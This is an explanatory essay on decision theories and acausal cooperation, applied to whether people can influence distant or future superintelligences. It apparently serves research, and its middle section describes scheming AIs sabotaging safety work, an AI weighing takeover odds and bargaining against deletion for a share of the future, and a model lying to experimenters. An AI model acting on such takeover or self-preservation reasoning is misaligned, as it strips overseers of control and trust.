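# Whether to act now to influence distant, alien or future superintelligences

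## The question and the decision theories behind it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Under the most familiar theory, an agent should choose the option that would have the best effects. Under rival theories, a choice can also matter because of what it implies about the choices of other minds, including minds it could never affect. If one of these rival theories is right, people alive today may have reason to consider superintelligences they will never meet when deciding how to act.

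A superintelligence is a mind, probably artificial, that far exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive task. The singularity is a common name for the point at which such a mind first exists on Earth, and a pre-singularity action is anything people do before then. An agent's causal reach is the part of the world that its actions can affect, which is limited because no signal travels faster than light. Superintelligences built later on Earth will fall within our causal reach. A civilisation is distant if we can neither send anything to it nor receive anything from it, because it is too far away in space or in another universe.

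Suppose an AI developer has a few spare months of research time. It could use them to make its system considerate towards distant civilisations, so that the system leaves some room for their values when it decides how to use the resources around it. Those civilisations will never know about this and can send nothing in return. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that people may still have both moral and prudential reason to build superintelligence of roughly this kind. He wants it to respect the norms of the "cosmic host", his name for whatever entities dominate at the largest scale.

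Those months would be well spent only if the civilisations exist, the developer's choice somehow bears on what they do, and the developer cares about the result. Any kindness they returned would take place beyond the visible universe, so a developer who cares only about what happens within it would gain nothing.

### Reasons to think the world is large

Bostrom thinks advanced civilisations or comparable beings probably exist somewhere beyond Earth, and he gives several independent arguments for this. The simplest is based on the size of space. If the universe is flat or open, looks much the same everywhere and is simply connected (it does not wrap around on itself, as the surface of a doughnut does), then it is infinite and contains infinitely many civilisations, including infinitely many very advanced ones. Even a finite universe could be large enough to hold a great many. Bostrom says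 that astronomical observation supports an infinite or immensely large universe, but he thinks other civilisations are arguably not even likely in the part we can see, so the civilisations this argument supports are mostly distant.

The case for other universes is more speculative. Some theories of cosmic inflation, the very rapid early expansion of space, predict a vast or infinite number of them. String theory seems to allow a vast number of vacuum states, each of which might correspond to a universe, though a state the theory allows may not be the state of any actual universe.

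The many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, on which every outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, is harder to use. It implies that enormous numbers of branches contain civilisations. But most of these branches may have little weight in the theory's mathematics, and Bostrom allows that a decision-maker should perhaps discount them to match. In that case, the expected amount of alien civilisation is no greater than in a single world.

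Bostrom put forward the simulation argument two decades earlier. A civilisation with enough computing power could run huge numbers of detailed simulations of people like us. Either almost no civilisation gets that far, or almost no civilisation that does is interested in running many simulations, or simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones and we are probably simulated. The argument does not settle which of these is true, but Bostrom thinks it gives the last a significant probability. If we do live in a simulation, then at least one simulator exists.

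Some philosophers would raise all these probabilities further because they accept the self-indication assumption, under which a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers. Other philosophers reject this assumption.

None of the routes is secure on its own, and Bostrom gives no figures for them. The case for a large world is stronger than any one route because only one has to succeed. A simulator, however, would not be distant in the relevant sense, since it could presumably reach into every part of our world. The developer's problem, in which no signals pass in either direction, arises mainly from a very large universe or from other universes.

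### Newcomb's problem

Whether a choice on Earth can bear on anything in such places depends on which decision theory one uses. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she forecast one-boxing, and then she left.

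| | She forecast one-boxing | She forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Given that the agent takes one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so the expected value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Given that the agent takes both, the opaque box is 99% likely to be empty, and the expected value is only 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one box.

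An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best effects. She can't change a forecast that has already been made, so she uses the same probability *p* that the opaque box is full for both acts. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both boxes. A good predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty.

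In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) explain the difference using a fact *s* that the act *a* does not cause, such as what the opaque box contains. An EDT agent weighs outcomes by P(*s* | *a*), the probability of *s* given the act, while a CDT agent weighs them by P(*s*). The theories can therefore disagree whenever these probabilities differ, even if the predictor is far from perfect. With these payoffs, EDT favours one-boxing once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Everitt and colleagues give everyday examples, such as employers judging whether an employee is trustworthy, and add that an AI system is even easier to predict because the predictor may have its source code.

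EDT also has a well-known problem. In one thought experiment, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. A CDT agent smokes, because abstaining would not remove the lesion. A simple EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, and gives up the pleasure without lowering her risk of cancer.

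Defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence". The lesion works by producing a craving, which the agent can notice before she decides. Once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion. But Weirich (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, explains that Ellery Eells used the same reasoning to argue that an EDT agent who knows her own beliefs and desires will also two-box. If self-knowledge always had this effect, the defence would leave EDT recommending nothing that CDT does not. Weirich reports doubts that it always does, because some agents do not know their own motives and a predictor may understand an agent's decision-making better than the agent does.

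Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) so that an agent could get the million in Newcomb's problem and still smoke in the smoking lesion problem. An FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, with no signal between them, because they compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It doesn't hold between the colors of two calculators that both happen to be pink, because if one owner had bought a green calculator instead, the other calculator would still be pink.

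In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's reasoning, so when the FDT agent imagines reaching a different conclusion, she also imagines a different prediction. Like the EDT agent, she calculates an expected payoff of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes one. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't depend on a model of her reasoning, so she treats her risk of cancer as the same whether or not she smokes, and she chooses to smoke.

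The calculators in the example need not be on the same planet. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine finding two on different sides of the universe, where humans and aliens had each worked out arithmetic, and they suggest that two species might likewise arrive separately at the same decision theory. But FDT is incomplete in a way that matters for the developer's decision. An FDT agent must ask what would follow if a fixed mathematical function gave an output that it does not in fact give, and there is no accepted method for answering. Yudkowsky and Soares take as given a map of which things depend on the function, and they call drawing such a map from evidence perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The map is easy to guess for an exact duplicate or a detailed simulation, but nobody knows how to draw it for an alien civilisation whose reasoning only partly resembles ours.

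FDT also differs from EDT once the agent has seen the outcome. If both boxes are transparent and the agent sees the million, its choice gives it no further evidence about whether the box is full, so EDT and CDT agents both take the extra $1,000. A predictor who foresees this will almost never fill the box for them. An EDT agent would therefore pay to be blindfolded before seeing the boxes. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000, so the predictor usually fills the box for it.

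Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned its particular situation. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes an agent that picks the best output for its decision algorithm across all the possible worlds it cares about, without first discarding the worlds that its observations rule out.

Dai's example is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. If the predictor never errs, a policy of paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves her with $100 either way. An agent who sees heads knows that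 paying will bring her nothing. CDT and EDT agents refuse at that point, though either would have agreed to a policy of paying before the toss, while a UDT agent still pays.

UDT and FDT agree in Newcomb's original problem. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the preferred version of FDT, like UDT, compares whole policies rather than single acts.

### An exact copy in another room

The same structure appears without a predictor when two agents reason alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs Yudkowsky and Soares use, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the players are exact copies of each other, in separate rooms, with the same information and no way to contact each other.

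Each copy faces the table above, with "she forecast one-boxing" replaced by "my copy cooperates". David Lewis pointed out this equivalence in 1979. A CDT agent reasons that her choice doesn't affect her copy's, and that defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever her copy does. Her copy reasons the same way, so both defect and leave with $1,000 each. An EDT agent treats her own cooperation as conclusive evidence that her copy cooperates, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. FDT and UDT agents also cooperate, but they do so because the same reasoning is under way in both rooms, and they ask which decision it should reach.

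No message passes between the rooms, and it doesn't matter whether they are ten metres or ten billion light years apart. This relation is called acausal influence, meaning that one agent's choice is evidence for another's, or logically tied to it, without causing it. The word "influence" is contentious, since a causal decision theorist will say that the choices are only correlated.

### The dispute over CDT

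The case for CDT starts from the purpose of acting, which Weirich takes to be producing good outcomes, not signs of them. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. Similarly, Weirich calls cooperation with a copy auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but doesn't cause it. The dominance argument makes a similar point using payoffs. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so whatever they are, a person gets $1,000 more by taking both.

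One-boxers, however, end up rich, and causal decision theorists do not deny it. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, accepts that most people who rationally two-box will leave with $1,000 while almost all the irrational one-boxers become millionaires. On this view, the problem rewards irrationality. Weirich adds that a CDT agent who expects to meet the predictor has good reason to become a one-boxer in advance, because that would cause the predictor to fill the box. He thinks it can be rational to cultivate a disposition even though the act it produces is irrational.

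Yudkowsky and Soares reject the charge that Newcomb's problem is rigged. A predictor who paid only people who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet would be rewarding a method of deciding, and nobody would take that as support for choosing alphabetically. Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, however the agent decides, and that choice is up to the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares also find it odd that a theory of rational choice should advise its followers to stop using it as soon as they can, though some causal decision theorists accept that consequence.

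Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, uses causalists' own principles to argue against CDT. The commentary *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* formulates the simplest argument for two-boxing as the rule that agents should not choose an act when they know that some identifiable alternative would leave them better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this rule for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, and that CDT breaks the rule for sequences. Weirich replies that an agent controls only one choice at a time, so a sequence is rational if each choice in it is.

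Ahmed's second case is harder to dismiss. Someone offers you a choice between two bets on the proposition that the past was such as to cause you to take the second bet now. The first bet pays $10 if the proposition is true and costs $1 if it is false. The second pays $1 if it is true and costs $10 if it is false. The first bet is better whatever the past was like, so CDT seems to recommend it. But anyone who takes the first bet loses $1, because the proposition is then false, while anyone who takes the second wins $1.

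These arguments have not settled the question. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two-boxing, 21.3% favoured one-boxing, and nearly half favoured neither. The wealth of one-boxers is less decisive than it seems, because CDT already grants that a disposition to one-box is profitable. The dispute is over whether a theory of rationality should judge the act or the disposition behind it. The exact copy is a more awkward case for CDT, because no outside judge hands out prizes and the two agents leave themselves worse off through their own choices. A reader can still consistently accept CDT, but should then reject every later step that treats a choice on Earth as a reason to expect better treatment from somewhere Earth cannot affect.

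### Causing, correlating and being predictable

The developer's months of work could bear on other superintelligences through three channels, and the four theories differ over which of them count.

| Channel | CDT | EDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice causes something | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The choice correlates with another agent's choice | No | Yes, if the correlation survives self-knowledge | Only if both choices depend on the same reasoning |
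| Another agent predicts the choice | Only if the choice can still affect the prediction | Yes, until the agent learns the outcome | Yes, even afterwards |

The developer can causally influence the systems that Earth will build and, through them, any civilisations those systems later meet, but cannot causally influence distant minds.

If developers on many worlds face similar decisions and think about them in similar ways, one developer's choice to be considerate is some evidence that others choose likewise. This idea underlies evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). EDT and FDT can recommend different choices here, as they did in the lesion case. Suppose that two species are both generous because similar evolutionary pressures made them so, but their deliberations have nothing in common. An EDT agent might still count generosity in one species as evidence of generosity in the other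 when deciding what to do. An FDT agent would treat that correlation as irrelevant to its choice, like the colour of the calculators.

Prediction requires more of the other party, because a distant superintelligence would have to work out how people here are likely to choose, without any signal from Earth, and then act on that prediction. In acausal trade, both sides do this. CDT gives the developer no reason to take part. A CDT agent prepares for Newcomb's predictor because the preparation will causally affect the forecast, but nothing on Earth can causally affect a distant mind's forecast.

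If a simulator is running our world and watching it, however, the developer's choice affects what the simulator sees by ordinary cause and effect, so even a strict follower of CDT would have to take that effect into account.

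## Promises, messages and signals that reach later minds

A superintelligence built on Earth will inherit much of what people leave behind, including their writings, their money and the signals they have sent into space. These can affect its behaviour through ordinary cause and effect, so even a follower of CDT has reason to think about what to leave. But the mind that finds a message or a promise may be far more capable than the people who wrote it and may not share their values.

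### Texts written for future AIs

In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) writes directly to future AIs. He expects any AI that wants to improve itself to read what humans have written about AI, and he writes above all for AIs whose goals have nothing to do with human welfare. His main audience is the "Young AI", which has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He considers this kind the most dangerous because it faces competitors as well as humans who may try to stop it.

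Turchin argues that sparing humanity would serve almost any goal the AI might have, and he does not try to change its goals. If the AI rewrites itself too quickly, it may create a successor it can't control, so it should go slowly and accept human help. It may also be living in a simulation whose owners are testing how it treats its creators, an idea that builds on Rolf Nelson's 2007 proposal for deterring rogue AIs. Sparing humanity would also use few of its resources. Turchin estimates that if an AI had the energy of a whole galaxy, one millionth of it would give humanity the output of about 100,000 stars.

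Many of these arguments resemble Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous payoff is supposed to settle what to do. Critics reply that equally small chances favor the opposite choice. Turchin answers that this case isn't symmetrical, because an AI that spares humans can still kill them later but can't undo killing them. That is a good answer if the AI loses little by waiting. But waiting may be dangerous for a Young AI, since living humans could switch it off or build a rival. Turchin says that the danger humans pose and the resources they occupy matter to an AI only early in its rise, but that is when he expects it to read his text.

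Arguments are also of limited use, because a superintelligence could probably find any sound one without help. A text is more likely to matter if its reader is still immature, or if it contains a fact the reader couldn't deduce, such as what humans have promised to do.

Writing can also affect an AI without persuading it, because developers train their systems on huge quantities of text. According to Transformer's 2026 article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the AI company Anthropic partly blames misaligned behaviour in its models on the dystopian science fiction in their training data. This supports Turchin's belief that writing about AI shapes AI, but not his hope that good arguments will shape it.

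Turchin accepts that his message could do harm. An AI that already served its makers might conclude that it was in a simulation and start serving imaginary simulators instead, so he tells benevolent AIs to ignore the text. He guesses that publishing it improves humanity's chances of survival by on the order of 1 per cent, and he presents it as a last defence for when all others have failed.

### Promises to pay an AI later

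A promise, unlike an argument, changes what the AI stands to gain. *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concerns AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to take over. The developer would ask such an AI to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report the security holes it knows about. In return, the developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI could spend the money on, for example, a cause it favours or computing time to work out what it values, so long as the spending did no harm.

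An earlier proposal, *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, explains why ordinary training can't do the same job. Developers can reward good behaviour in training only if they can tell it from bad behaviour. Rewarding confessions of misalignment would teach every AI to confess, including aligned ones.

When humans pay an AI depends on what they can check. They can pay at once if it shows them a hidden flaw, but if it claims that it never sabotaged its work, they may have to wait years for tools that can confirm this. Redwood Research therefore expects most of the money to stay in escrow until society has come safely through the arrival of advanced AI and can judge the AI's past conduct.

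*Let’s compensate misaligned AIs* expresses the AI's choice as an inequality. Let *C* be the value of the compensation to the AI and *T* the value to it of an AI takeover. Let *h* be the chance that humans stay in control even if this AI works against them, and *d* the chance that its working against them is what makes them lose. The AI does better by cooperating if

*h* × *C* > *d* × (*T* − *C*).

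The left side is the compensation the AI would lose by defecting when humans were going to win anyway. The right side is what it would gain when its defection decides the outcome. If *T* is 100, *h* is 50% and *d* is 1%, compensation worth about 2 is enough. If the AI thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that humans will pay, they must promise it something worth about 8. But if *d* is 20%, the AI needs about 29 even when it is certain humans will pay, and at a one-in-four chance it would need a promise worth more than the takeover itself. This is why the proposals concentrate on early AIs, which Redwood Research defines as those with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

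How much humans must offer also depends on how the AI values resources. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers an AI that values each additional unit as much as the last. If it has a 50% chance of taking over, humans must offer it more than half the universe. Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025) also accounts for distrust. Suppose humans sincerely offer half of all future resources, there is a 50% chance that they follow through, and the AI halves the offer's value again because it can't be sure of the evidence it sees. The offer is then worth 12.5% of future resources to the AI, enough to deter a takeover attempt with perhaps a 10% chance of success. Finnveden is hesitant about offering half of all future resources for so little benefit.

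An AI that wants only a little is easier to satisfy, but promising it something may also add less. Finnveden thinks that if early AIs helped to prevent a takeover, at least one person in a thousand would probably want to give them a thousandth of their own resources out of sympathy. If those people held an average share, that would come to a millionth of all resources. An AI content with a millionth could therefore expect to get it without a promise, and Finnveden guesses that a strong promise might raise its confidence by about ten percentage points.

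### Dividing the future with an AI that might win

An example from 2026 involves a stronger, slightly superhuman AI that estimates it has a 20% chance of taking over and a further 10% chance of accidentally destroying the world in the attempt. If it could not negotiate, its best option would probably be to try. Instead it proposes a deal in which it does not attempt a takeover, humans do not delete it, and they divide the future 75/25.

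If both sides value resources in proportion to their amount, the AI expects 20% of the future from fighting and humans expect 70%. The other 10% is lost in the accident. A deal saves that 10%, so both sides gain from any split that gives the AI between 20% and 30%. The proposed 25% divides the savings equally. If the developers then reveal defences that cut the AI's chance of success to 5%, and the risk of accident stays the same, the acceptable range for the AI's share falls to 5% to 15%.

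These figures are only illustrative. The AI's share need not match its chance of winning, because a fair division could depend on many other things and some uses of resources might please both sides. Either side might also reasonably accept less than its average outcome from fighting to avoid the risk of a one-time gamble. No company has the authority to promise a quarter of the future, and the calculation also assumes that the AI fully trusts humans to keep the bargain. If it believes there is an 80% chance that they will, its 25% is worth 20%, no more than it expected from fighting.

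### Why an AI might doubt the promise

An AI has unusually good reasons to suspect a trick. Potham (2026), in *Making Credible Deals With AI*, points out that the developer controls its training data, what it sees while working and the results of any search it makes. The foundation's website and a signed contract could both be forgeries. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) notes that no law protects AIs from fraud. Under its draft policy, a company would promise, with narrow exceptions, not to deceive its AIs in statements that carry special markers. It would also keep a copy of every AI it deploys so that it could compensate them later.

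The AI must also believe that the policy is real, and the same developer could fake evidence of that too. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests that an AI might reason that if humans can deceive it about everything, it can do little to improve its situation, so it should act as if the world is broadly as it seems. An AI that does AI research will also have some idea of how hard it is to fool an AI, so it could trust evidence that would cost more to forge than the deal would cost to honour.

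In the one experiment with a real payment, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, a way to object to tasks it didn't want to do, to see whether it would then stop lying to the experimenters. They also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Transformer reports that the model took the deal over 75% of the time and that the researchers donated the $4,000. But the money had no more effect than the chance to bring an objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment shows that an open offer can change an AI's behaviour, but not that the prospect of payment does.

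Even an AI that believed in the offer could not be sure that humans will still want to pay. Once it has helped them, they would save money by breaking the promise and would still have the benefit of its help. The people who made the promise may also have lost power to others who never agreed to it and who could seize the AI's assets. People who follow causal decision theory (CDT) would keep their word only if they cared about keeping it, or if breaking it had other bad consequences, such as losing the trust of later AIs.

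There are some reasons to hope that people would keep their promises to pay AIs. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* notes that payment would be cheap for a civilisation spreading through space, and that many of the people who made the promise might still be alive. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that people who feel a moral duty towards AIs would have another reason to pay. Redwood Research also mentions that keeping promises might be evidence about how other civilisations behave.

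*A taxonomy of barriers* recommends paying quickly, in a form that the AI can check and humans cannot take back. This removes most of the AI's need to trust humans, but humans must trust the AI if they pay before they can verify what they have bought. Quick payment therefore works best for evidence of misalignment, which humans can inspect immediately, and much less well for a promise never to attempt a takeover.

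Humans have an advantage over a later, stronger AI in bidding for an early AI's help, because the later AI doesn't exist yet and cannot make an offer. The early AI might still help it take over in the hope that it will be grateful. Redwood Research compares the early AI to someone who betrays a besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will reward him, which has sometimes ended badly for the traitor.

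### Rewards for people who helped

Some people hope for a similar reward themselves. They expect a superintelligence, or the civilisation that controls it, to reward those who helped bring it about safely. Suppose Ana spends ten years on AI safety and a superintelligence later considers giving her a galaxy. Any expectation of the gift has already had its effect on her work, so giving it to her can't cause her to have helped more. A superintelligence that follows CDT and cares only about its own goals will therefore keep the galaxy, unless rewarding Ana would encourage someone else to help. If Ana can foresee this, the hope of a galaxy gives her no reason to help.

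The reward, then, can motivate Ana only if she predicts it and the superintelligence will still have a reason to give it once her work is over. It might be grateful, or humans might have built it to reward past help. It might instead follow UDT and reward her because a policy of doing so would have drawn more help from people who foresaw it, much as an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. This last reason applies only if Ana's expectation depends on what the superintelligence would do, and she may be unable to predict a mind so far beyond her own. She must also expect to be better off if she helps, and she would have less to gain if the superintelligence gave everyone a splendid life whether or not they had helped.

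One optimist estimates about a 70% chance that future civilisations will spend a decent amount of resources on such rewards if the transition to superintelligence goes well. He points out that employers and prize committees already reward good work after the fact. Sceptics reply that employers do this to keep their staff, and that large material rewards for past benefactors are rare. Scientists and reformers have mostly received statues and prizes, while reparations have gone to victims of injustice.

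This history doesn't settle the matter, because no earlier society was rich enough to be a fair test. A more serious problem is that nobody has made an offer in advance. One sceptic would be more hopeful if an AI lab or a government had ever talked of paying at least a hundred-millionth of the resources in reach for each one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of catastrophe. At that rate, the total payment would be at most 1% of those resources. Until someone with the power to pay makes such an offer, Ana has to guess both the terms and whether anyone will honour them.

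### Warnings to other civilisations

Under one proposal, humans would use large radio transmitters to warn any listening aliens that Earth may soon create a misaligned superintelligence. The message would tell them not to run any code or build any machine that Earth sends until they know who sent it. Our signals could reach these aliens, so they would not be distant in the sense used here.

The warning is meant to influence the AI on Earth as much as the aliens. A misaligned AI might spread fastest by transmitting instructions that lead another civilisation to unwittingly build a copy of it. A warning sent first would arrive first and make this harder, so the AI would have less to gain from taking over Earth. Suppose the AI gets nothing from a failed takeover, and leaving humans in control is worth 20% as much to it as a successful one. It should then attempt a takeover if its chance of success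 is above 20%. If the warning cut the value of success by 1%, the threshold would rise only to 20.2%.

The message could also ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well. Supporters suggest aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, because the AI would have to wait roughly five million years for a reply before it could conclude that nobody was there. Until then, it would have some reason to keep humans alive.

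Critics doubt that anyone could detect the signal over such distances, and fear that it could expose humanity to hostile civilisations. Supporters answer that Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, and that humanity will have its own superintelligence before anyone can respond. But unlike signs of life, the warning would reveal that humanity is about to build something dangerous, which might give even a peaceful civilisation a reason to attack. And a superintelligence won't protect humanity if it is the misaligned one that the warning describes. If humans did build an aligned superintelligence, aliens who had heeded the warning might distrust everything it sent.

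The benefit and the danger of sending a signal both grow with the chance that someone detects it. An AI would ignore the signal if it could calculate that it was too weak to detect, but a signal strong enough to worry the AI would also be strong enough to reach an unfriendly listener.

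## How cooperating could be evidence that distant civilisations cooperate

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) relies on our choices being evidence of what similar agents elsewhere choose. It doesn't depend on contact, because our signals can't reach distant civilisations and they will never find out whether we kept our promises. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduced the idea with a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983.

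Twenty people get the same letter, and each must reply "C" or "D" without contacting the others. Replying C gives each of the other nineteen players $2, while replying D gives the player herself $5, so she always earns $5 more by choosing D, whatever the others do. But each player gets $38 if everyone chooses C and only $5 if everyone chooses D. In the letter, the organiser also says that he or she picked the players because they think alike about strange problems like this one.

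A CDT player chooses D. An EDT player asks what her reply suggests about the other replies. Each additional C from the others is worth $2 to her, so she should choose C if doing so raises the number of other Cs she expects by more than two and a half. It is enough if choosing C raises her estimate of the chance that each other player chose C by about 13 percentage points, so the others don't need to be exact copies of her.

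Oesterheld doubts that this reasoning matters much between people on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about what others will do than our own choices. Suppose a postal worker who predicts replies almost perfectly tells the player that 18 of the others will choose D. Choosing C herself would then give her almost no new evidence about the others, so an EDT player should switch to D. Nobody can give us a report like that about distant civilisations, so our own choices may be some of the best evidence about theirs.

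The argument extends to a large world only if that world contains many civilisations, some of which want different things from us. Agents who share our values would pursue them anyway, so we have little to gain by trading with them. Agents with different values can still reason similarly, because a decision theory specifies how to pursue goals, not which goals to have. Oesterheld points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, writers who both reject purely causal decision theory, disagree considerably about what is valuable.

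The last requirement is that agents can sometimes help one another while giving up little of what they value. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. Her next project could do one unit of good by her own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who value art, science and happy societies. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world full of interesting things and neglected misery, which she could relieve while giving up little art. If the two think alike, the first person's decision to help is evidence that the second helps too, and when both help, each does better by her own standards than if both had worked only on their own causes.

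*Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, an introduction to ECL by Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil, mentions another way helping could take few resources, which is that some goals are easy to satisfy together. It quotes an example from Richard Ngo in which one society cares almost entirely about happiness and another almost entirely about meaningful relationships. Either society could give its people both with slightly more resources than it would need to provide one.

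The agents we help don't have to be the ones who help us. Oesterheld illustrates this with six players in a circle, each of whom can give the next player $5 or keep $2. No player can repay the one who gave to her, but if they all reason alike, a player who gives has reason to expect that the player before her gives too. In the same way, a civilisation might help others that are too weak to help it in return, because stronger civilisations may be deciding whether to help it. It has no such reason to help agents who don't reason in this way at all. It can exclude them without losing the help of other cooperators, since those who adopted the same rule would still include it.

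### When helping pays

The argument so far favours cooperating but doesn't establish how large the benefits must be to justify it. To work that out, suppose an agent with values A is deciding whether to help agents with values B.

Let *c* be the loss to values A each time an agent with values A helps B, and let *b* be the gain to values A each time an agent with values B helps A. There are *nA* agents with values A and *nB* with values B. If one A agent helps, the probability that each other A agent helps goes up by *rA*, and the probability that each B agent helps goes up by *rB*.

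Her decision to help is therefore evidence of about *nA* × *rA* more helpers among those who share her values. By her own standards this is bad news, since each of them gives up *c*. It is also evidence of about *nB* × *rB* more helpers on the other side, and each of those brings her values *b*. EDT favours helping when

*b* × *nB* × *rB* > *c* × *nA* × *rA*.

Suppose there are a million agents of each kind, *rA* is 0.2 and *rB* is 0.02. If she helps, that is evidence that 200,000 more agents with her values help, giving up a total of 200,000*c*, and that 20,000 more agents with the other values help, providing benefits of 20,000*b*. So helping is worthwhile by her values only if *b* is more than ten times *c*.

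This threshold depends on the ratio between the two correlations and the ratio between the two populations. A larger universe with a thousand times as many agents on both sides would multiply both totals by a thousand, leaving the threshold unchanged. It would also stay the same if both correlations weakened in proportion. With *rA* at 0.002 and *rB* at 0.0002, *b* must still exceed ten times *c*.

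This simplification fails when there are few agents, because the formula leaves out the agent's own sacrifice, which is certain if she helps. Oesterheld works out a case with two agents, each 80% likely to do whatever the other does. If one agent helps, the other helps with probability 0.8, and if she doesn't, the other helps with probability 0.2. Helping is worth 0.8*b* to her and refusing is worth 0.2*b* + *c*, so she should help if *b* is more than five thirds of *c*.

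Nguyen and colleagues give a larger example with a million agents and a hundred sets of values, each held by 10,000 agents. An agent can take $1 for her own values or have $3 shared equally among all hundred sets. Her choice is evidence about what the others do. It raises the probability that another agent makes the same choice by 0.002 if that agent shares her values and by 0.001 if not. If she takes the dollar, her values gain about $21, which is her own $1 plus $1 from each of about 20 more agents who share her values. If she shares, her values get three cents from her own $3, but her choice is also evidence that about 990 more agents with other values share. Three cents from each of them brings the total to about $30.

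So she should share, but only because of the numbers chosen. If her influence over agents with other values were half as strong, sharing would bring in about $15, and she should take the dollar instead.

Likewise, agents with the other values have no reason to help us if doing so is a bad deal for them. In that case, our own willingness to help should not lead us to expect help from them.

### Choosing a compromise without talking

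The calculation assumes that every agent has one obvious way to help. In reality, agents would have many different sets of values, which could be combined in endless ways. Oesterheld argues that all cooperators should pursue the same weighted sum of everyone's values, because agents who each gave extra weight to their own values would miss some mutually beneficial trades.

The weights are hard to choose. Oesterheld shows that measuring each agent's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 and giving everyone equal weight can leave some agents worse off than if they had not cooperated. A millionaire who adopted this rule with a beggar would spend half her resources on his wishes and get little in return.

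Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, agrees that cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum to exhaust the gains from trade. He treats the choice of weights as a bargaining problem, defined by the outcomes the parties could reach together and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets without a compromise. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point and leaves no one worse off than at that point.

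Distant agents cannot talk to each other, so they cannot bargain, but they still need a compromise that each can expect the others to pick. Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution might work because it follows from a few plausible principles.

His model also allows for ignorance about who else exists. Each agent has a type, which covers her values and her circumstances, and each has beliefs about how likely other agents are to be of each type. With two types and a large population, a compromise benefits an agent if

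(probability that another agent is of the other type) × (what that agent's cooperation adds) > (probability that another agent is of her own type) × (what that agent's cooperation takes away).

This is the same helping condition, but with probabilities instead of head counts. Treutlein argues that these probabilities can also reflect doubts about whether the others reason similarly.

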